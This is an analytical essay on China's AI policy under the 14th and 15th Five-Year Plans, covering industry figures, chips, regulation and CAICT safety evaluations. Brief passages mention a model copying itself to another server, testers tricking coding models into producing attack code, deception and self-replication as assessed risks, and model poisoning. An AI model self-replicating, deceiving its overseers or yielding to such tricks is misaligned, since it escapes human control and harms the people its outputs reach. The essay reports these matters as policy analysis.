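*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* says in its headline that AI safety has entered a five-year plan "for the first time", but its text acknowledges the half-sentence on AI *anquan* in the 14th plan. The headline is easier to defend if that half-sentence was about cybersecurity, as its context suggests. But the Outline uses the same ambiguous word, and the only specific abuses listed in its passage on AI regulation are data misuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks. Concordia AI itself calls these a narrow subset of the possible risks. It would be more accurate to describe the Outline as the first five-year plan to set out a general system for managing AI risks.

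Concordia AI considers general mechanisms sensible in a document that must stay relevant for five years. This is fair, since a list of AI dangers written in 2021 would have become outdated. But someone still has to decide which dangers the mechanisms should detect, because a monitoring system designed to catch deepfakes would not detect a model copying itself to another server.

In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for Caixin, Chen (2026) calls the central government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Chen contrasts this tone with the success of Chinese developers, who had produced seven of the 28 language models that one index ranked smartest in March 2026. In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, comes close to the opposite view. He argues that AI has gone from a "sideshow" in the previous plan to a key part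 of the government's ambitions, and he points to the new plan's repeated calls to "accelerate" AI's development and spread.

The two writers compare the Outline with different things. It may well sound restrained next to the industry's results and ambitious next to the 2021 plan.

### Governance steps in 2026

The official reports of March 2026 follow most closely from the Recommendations. The premier's annual report to the legislature was the first to call for better AI governance, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The planning ministry promised to advance AI legislation and to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI *anquan* risks. The NPC's standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research", and Concordia AI concluded that a comprehensive law was not imminent. The industry minister went beyond the Recommendations when he told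 reporters that AI must remain under people's control.

Several other steps responded more to new products than to item 14. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reported that regulators wrote rules for AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) and banned AI partners for minors. TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 security threats. It concentrates on practical problems, such as data leaks and agents using tools without permission, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

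In September 2026, China's AI regulator warned publicly about loss of control and the biological risks of AI, according to Concordia AI (2026). The Central Committee had left loss of control out of the Recommendations less than a year earlier. TC260 also issued version 3.0 of its framework that month, shortly before a meeting between Xi and President Trump. TC260 updates the framework every year, so a new version was likely regardless of the Recommendations.

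Much of China's work on international AI standards also probably began before the plenum, since such standards usually take years to write. In November 2026 China's market regulator reported that the country had led the development of 78 of them, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 deal with general matters such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 with particular uses such as smart cities. China had also worked with other countries on a guideline for risks from generative AI, including deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a model.

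The planning agency's announcement of 3 November 2026 is more closely tied to the Recommendations. The agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards from development to deployment. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, the legislation would cover data, computing power and algorithms, as well as important uses of AI. Item 14 seeks to improve the supply of those three inputs, so the law may promote AI as much as restrain it. Officials also plan to monitor AI's effects on jobs and protect workers who lose theirs, which follows up on item 37.

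The reports that AiSeek summarises also link the planned standards to the possibility that increasingly capable AI could escape human control. Nothing similar appears in the Recommendations or in the Outline's chapter on AI governance, and the concern is closer to the regulator's warning in September. The reports give no date for the legislation or the standards.

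## How analysts judged China's AI policy of 2021 to 2025

In the first item of the Recommendations, which assesses the plan that was ending, the CPC Central Committee praised "fruitful advances in scientific and technological innovation" since 2021, without naming AI. Two items later, it admitted that demand was sluggish and that moving the economy to new sources of growth remained a formidable task. Ministries made the official claims about AI itself, at press conferences and in statistical releases between August 2025 and the spring of 2026.

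### Results against China's own targets

Officials could easily defend their record on the numerical targets. Science and Technology Daily's *China's Sci-tech Leap During 14th FYP Period* (2025) reported that China had met all three of the 14th plan's main indicators for innovation early. Spending on research and development reached 3.6 trillion yuan in 2024, 48 per cent more than in 2020, according to CGTN's *Highlights of tech innovation in China's 14th Five-Year Plan* (2025). That is growth of about 10 per cent a year, against a target of more than 7 per cent. The core industries of the digital economy produced 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024, passing the 10 per cent target a year early.

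These results give little information about AI. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025), the source of the 10.5 per cent figure, split the total into four groups. Digital technology applications made up 44 per cent and the manufacture of digital products 34 per cent. AI was not listed separately, and strong growth in phone manufacturing would also have raised the share. The newspaper's list of successes gave no figure for basic research, which was supposed to receive at least 8 per cent of research spending.

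The best-known result for AI alone is the size of the industry. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, with over 6,200 companies, according to Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026). The State Council's 2017 plan had set a target of 400 billion yuan for 2025. The reported figure also exceeds the plan's milestone for 2030, which was 1 trillion yuan in the translation DigiChina published.

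The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, valued China's core AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24 per cent from 2023, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). That growth rate implies the industry was worth over 700 billion yuan in 2023, which means China met its 2025 target at least two years early.

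The target and the result may not measure the same thing. If the industry was worth 15.2 billion yuan in 2017, as Caixin Global reported at the time, it grew 79-fold in eight years. That is an average of 73 per cent a year, three times the rate CAICT found for 2024. It is more likely that officials now count many more companies as "core" than that growth simply slowed.

The 2017 plan set a 2030 target of more than 10 trillion yuan for AI-related industries, and the planning ministry projected the same figure in March 2026. By official figures, the core industry is therefore five years ahead of schedule, while related industries are on schedule. A wider definition of "core" could explain the difference, but so could an AI sector that grew faster than its customers' use of AI. The plan also set a 2025 target of 5 trillion yuan for related industries, but the industry ministry's January 2026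 announcement, as reported by China Daily (2026), gave a figure only for the core industry.

The State Council also wanted AI to be the main force behind industrial upgrading by 2025. China probably missed this goal, if "main force" is taken seriously. Li Lecheng said that over 30 per cent of manufacturing firms had put AI to use, according to CGTN's *Value of China's AI industry hit 1.2 tln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is fast progress for a technology few factories used in 2017, but perhaps two thirds of manufacturers still had no AI application, and a firm with one camera checking products for scratches may count as a user.

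Officials also like to cite China's 60 per cent share of the world's AI patents, a figure Xinhua (2026) repeated from a report by the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy. In its 2017 plan, the State Council noted that China was already second in the world for AI patents and papers but lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software. Progress in those areas is a harder test than the patent count, and China did much better on algorithms than on chips.

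### Models and chips

The strongest evidence on algorithms is R1, a model trained to reason step by step, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models of the time, and DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. Other Chinese companies followed, and by June 2026 at least seven Chinese developers were making open-weight systems with "formidable capabilities" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington. The report is about the threat these systems pose to the United States, so it is unlikely to favor Chinese policy, but it may overstate the threat.

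How much the government contributed to this success is harder to determine. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, describes Hangzhou's AI scene as driven by the private sector. DeepSeek itself grew out of a hedge fund. State spending on universities, networks and power supply surely helped, but the planning ministry did not pick DeepSeek as the company that would close most of the gap.

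Chinese officials claimed progress on chips, but not full success. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, told a press conference on 14 August 2025 that the industry used to complain of lacking chips and operating systems (缺芯少魂, roughly "short of chips and missing a soul"), but that these problems were gradually being solved. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported as evidence that 1.19 billion devices ran on Huawei's HarmonyOS and related software. Liu also said that China had a complete industrial chain for chips, from design to equipment, but gave no figure for how good the chips were.

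HarmonyOS also matters less for AI than one would expect from its numbers, because a phone's operating system does not help anyone train a large model. Training requires software tools that make efficient use of thousands of AI chips working together, and Kong and Li count the weak tools for Chinese chips among the country's persistent problems. They also find that AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon still lag in performance. They report advances by companies in Shanghai, including production of 14-nanometre chips and tools for etching much finer ones. But export controls still restrict China's access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from idling. One Chinese maker of this memory was reportedly within two generations of the leading foreign products.

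Chinese officials did not really dispute this. *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies* (Li Menghan, 2025) reports that the science minister, Yin Hejun, spoke of "internationally influential innovations" in large models and humanoid robots the day after the Fourth Plenum. Yin said that new model algorithms and high-end computing chips still needed work.

China's total computing power looks much better. It had 1,590 EFLOPS of capacity for AI at the end of 2025 (one EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second), the second-largest pool in the world according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Yet Kong and Li report that some data centres are partly idle. A shortage and a surplus can exist at the same time because training a frontier model requires a great many fast chips tightly connected in one place. Slower chips scattered over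 several western provinces can handle smaller jobs but cannot easily replace such a cluster. The national computing network should put some of the idle capacity to use, though Kong and Li doubt that it can fully make up for the missing chips.

Anyone who measures China against the American frontier will rate it lower than its own ministries do. Kong and Li wrote in January 2026 that foreign models still did better on frontier benchmarks. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they remain some months behind the strongest American systems. The chip gap has lasted longer. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society collection written after that summer's World AI Conference, describes a Chinese AI sector that is still working around its lack of computing power. Probably the most impressive thing about China's record in these years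 is that its models are only months behind while its chips are much further behind. This is also a reason to expect the model gap to be sensitive to chip supply.

### Profits and productivity

Kong and Li think China's greatest strength in AI is using it in products and services. They cite factory inspection, medical imaging, warehouse robots and driverless taxis, and credit city governments with giving companies access to roads, data and customers on a scale that start-ups could not have arranged themselves.

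The financial results are less convincing. Large trials of driverless taxis have yet to show that a ride can earn more than it costs. Arcesati writes that many Chinese AI companies are struggling to make a profit, and some of the local governments backing AI+ are short of cash. These problems don't prove that the policy failed, since American AI companies have also lost a great deal of money, and a city may accept a loss on driverless taxis to attract an industry. But if dozens of cities do this for the same industry, most will lose money without attracting it. Kong and Li add that the inland provinces expected to host much of the nation's computing capacity lag behind in skilled workers and in turning research into business.

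Arcesati's more basic objection is that nobody has shown lasting productivity gains from AI. She particularly doubts that rigid government agencies and state-owned enterprises are ready to reorganise their work around it. The official figures on the number of AI companies, their sales and the share of factories with an AI application measure effort or adoption, not productivity.

Officials also had little data on jobs. According to China Daily, Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, said in January 2026 that restructuring did not mean jobs would disappear, and pointed out that earlier technologies had eventually created new work. That new work sometimes took decades to appear.

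### Many rules and no AI law

China issued binding AI rules earlier than most countries. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies wrote four main sets, each for one kind of technology or problem:

- rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a user, in force from March 2022
- rules on synthetic media, including deepfakes, in force from January 2023
- interim measures on generative AI services, in force from August 2023
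- rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force from September 2025

TC260 released the first version of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second a year later. The October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law then added AI to a national statute but imposed no new duties on developers.

In June 2023, the State Council announced that it would prepare an AI law. Two groups of scholars wrote model laws to show what the law might contain, one led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. According to *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk by Kwan Yee Ng for Concordia AI, both drafts had special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI.

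Work on a general AI law then slowed. In 2024, a senior official of the legislature suggested that it was better to apply existing rules flexibly and let local governments try out policies first. The legislature's later plans were vaguer, and in late 2025 Concordia AI described a general law as still under consideration but no longer urgent. The Party leadership had called in July 2024 for an oversight system to ensure AI safety, but evidently did not think that such a system needed a statute.

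There is a good case for regulating AI step by step. A general law written in 2021 might have covered face recognition in great detail and chatbots hardly at all. With the step-by-step approach, measures on generative AI took effect about nine months after ChatGPT's release. Local trials also let officials find a bad rule in one city before it applies to the whole country. By the time of Ng's talk, six provinces and cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, had policies on large models or general AI. These policies mostly promoted development, but included some provisions on ethics and testing.

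Zhou argued for a single AI law in a journal essay that Concordia AI summarised. He finds the existing mix of principles, sector rules and low-level regulations fragmented, with weak enforcement, poor coordination and unclear authority. He wants a law that covers an AI system from design to retirement and limits how far officials and companies can use AI to expand their own power. He opposes developing first and regulating later because some AI risks are systemic and need legal attention early. After such a law is in place, he would give the State Council a "safety valve", the power to suspend the development or deployment of a specific high-risk technology, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. He has in mind superintelligent systems, which he thinks could threaten human survival.

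Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed. His complaint about unclear authority has some support from the business side, where Kong and Li argue that uncertainty over rules on generative AI, content and data sharing raises costs for start-ups. They see this as a danger of heavy regulation, but a single clear law could reduce the uncertainty, and start-ups might well prefer one strict rule to several that are still changing.

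This dispute bears on whether China met its 2017 milestone of an initial system of AI laws and ethical norms. Four sets of binding rules, a registry of algorithms and a national framework seem enough for an "initial" system, so China probably met the milestone. Zhou could agree and still think the system inadequate.

### What the safety tests covered

The 2017 plan also called for the ability to assess and control AI's *anquan* risks by 2025. CAICT's tests are the best evidence of how far that ability had developed, because they covered models from several companies and CAICT published the results regularly.

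CAICT tested fifteen models for hallucination, which is when a model presents something false as if it were true. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that every model had a hallucination rate above 10 per cent, with large differences between them. The rate depends on how hard the questions are, so it does not mean that one answer in ten is wrong in ordinary use, but it does show that no developer in the group had solved the problem.

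In a separate test in July 2025 of fifteen open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, according to Concordia AI, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 per cent of the time when faced with more advanced ways of tricking them. CAICT, a government institute, published these findings although they reflect badly on three of the country's leading developers.

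Jeffrey Ding, the American political scientist who writes ChinAI, at first thought that CAICT's testing had narrowed. Its first round in April 2024 had included questions about a model's appetite for power and hostility to humanity, but a May 2025 update reported only on hallucination. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he withdrew the claim because he had overlooked the tests of coding models. He still objects that most results are anonymous. CAICT reported that harmful output from one 2025 Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving, but it did not name the model, so a hospital choosing between products cannot use the result.

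The larger gap is in which risks are tested. CAICT observed that foreign safety tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with the country's laws, policies and values. A model could score very well on such a test by refusing to discuss banned political topics and still help someone make a dangerous virus. Concordia AI was surprised that CAICT's safety report of November 2025 did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, because the institute's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public.

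The same report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. It gives loss of control over very advanced AI a "medium-low" priority because CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term, though extremely severe. The report still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The method's weakness is that it gives a risk lower priority when the technology is immature, even if the defences would take many years to develop.

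Developers have to assess the safety of their generative AI services before registering them. In February 2024, TC260 told them to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but Ng noted that its document set no concrete tests for these. Three months later, the first draft of the national standard based on that document did not specify the long-term risks. Ng was still fairly hopeful, because regulators who became worried about biological weapons could add tests for them to the existing procedure.

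Industry bodies were no stricter. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that several influential associations had set up safety projects, mainly on content and data security. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the two groups that drafted model laws, has said that Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to ChinAI, she said the regulation relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government in time.

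At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies from several countries voluntarily promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had done so, though it called compliance elsewhere patchy too. DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments by Chinese developers.

Research institutes were more active. In February 2025 a group of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That July the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, together with test results. Concordia AI therefore takes part in this work and is also one of the main sources on it, though it has also reported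 unfavourable results. In May 2026 it reported in *AI Safety in China* that, among the frontier models it monitors, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Three months later it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.
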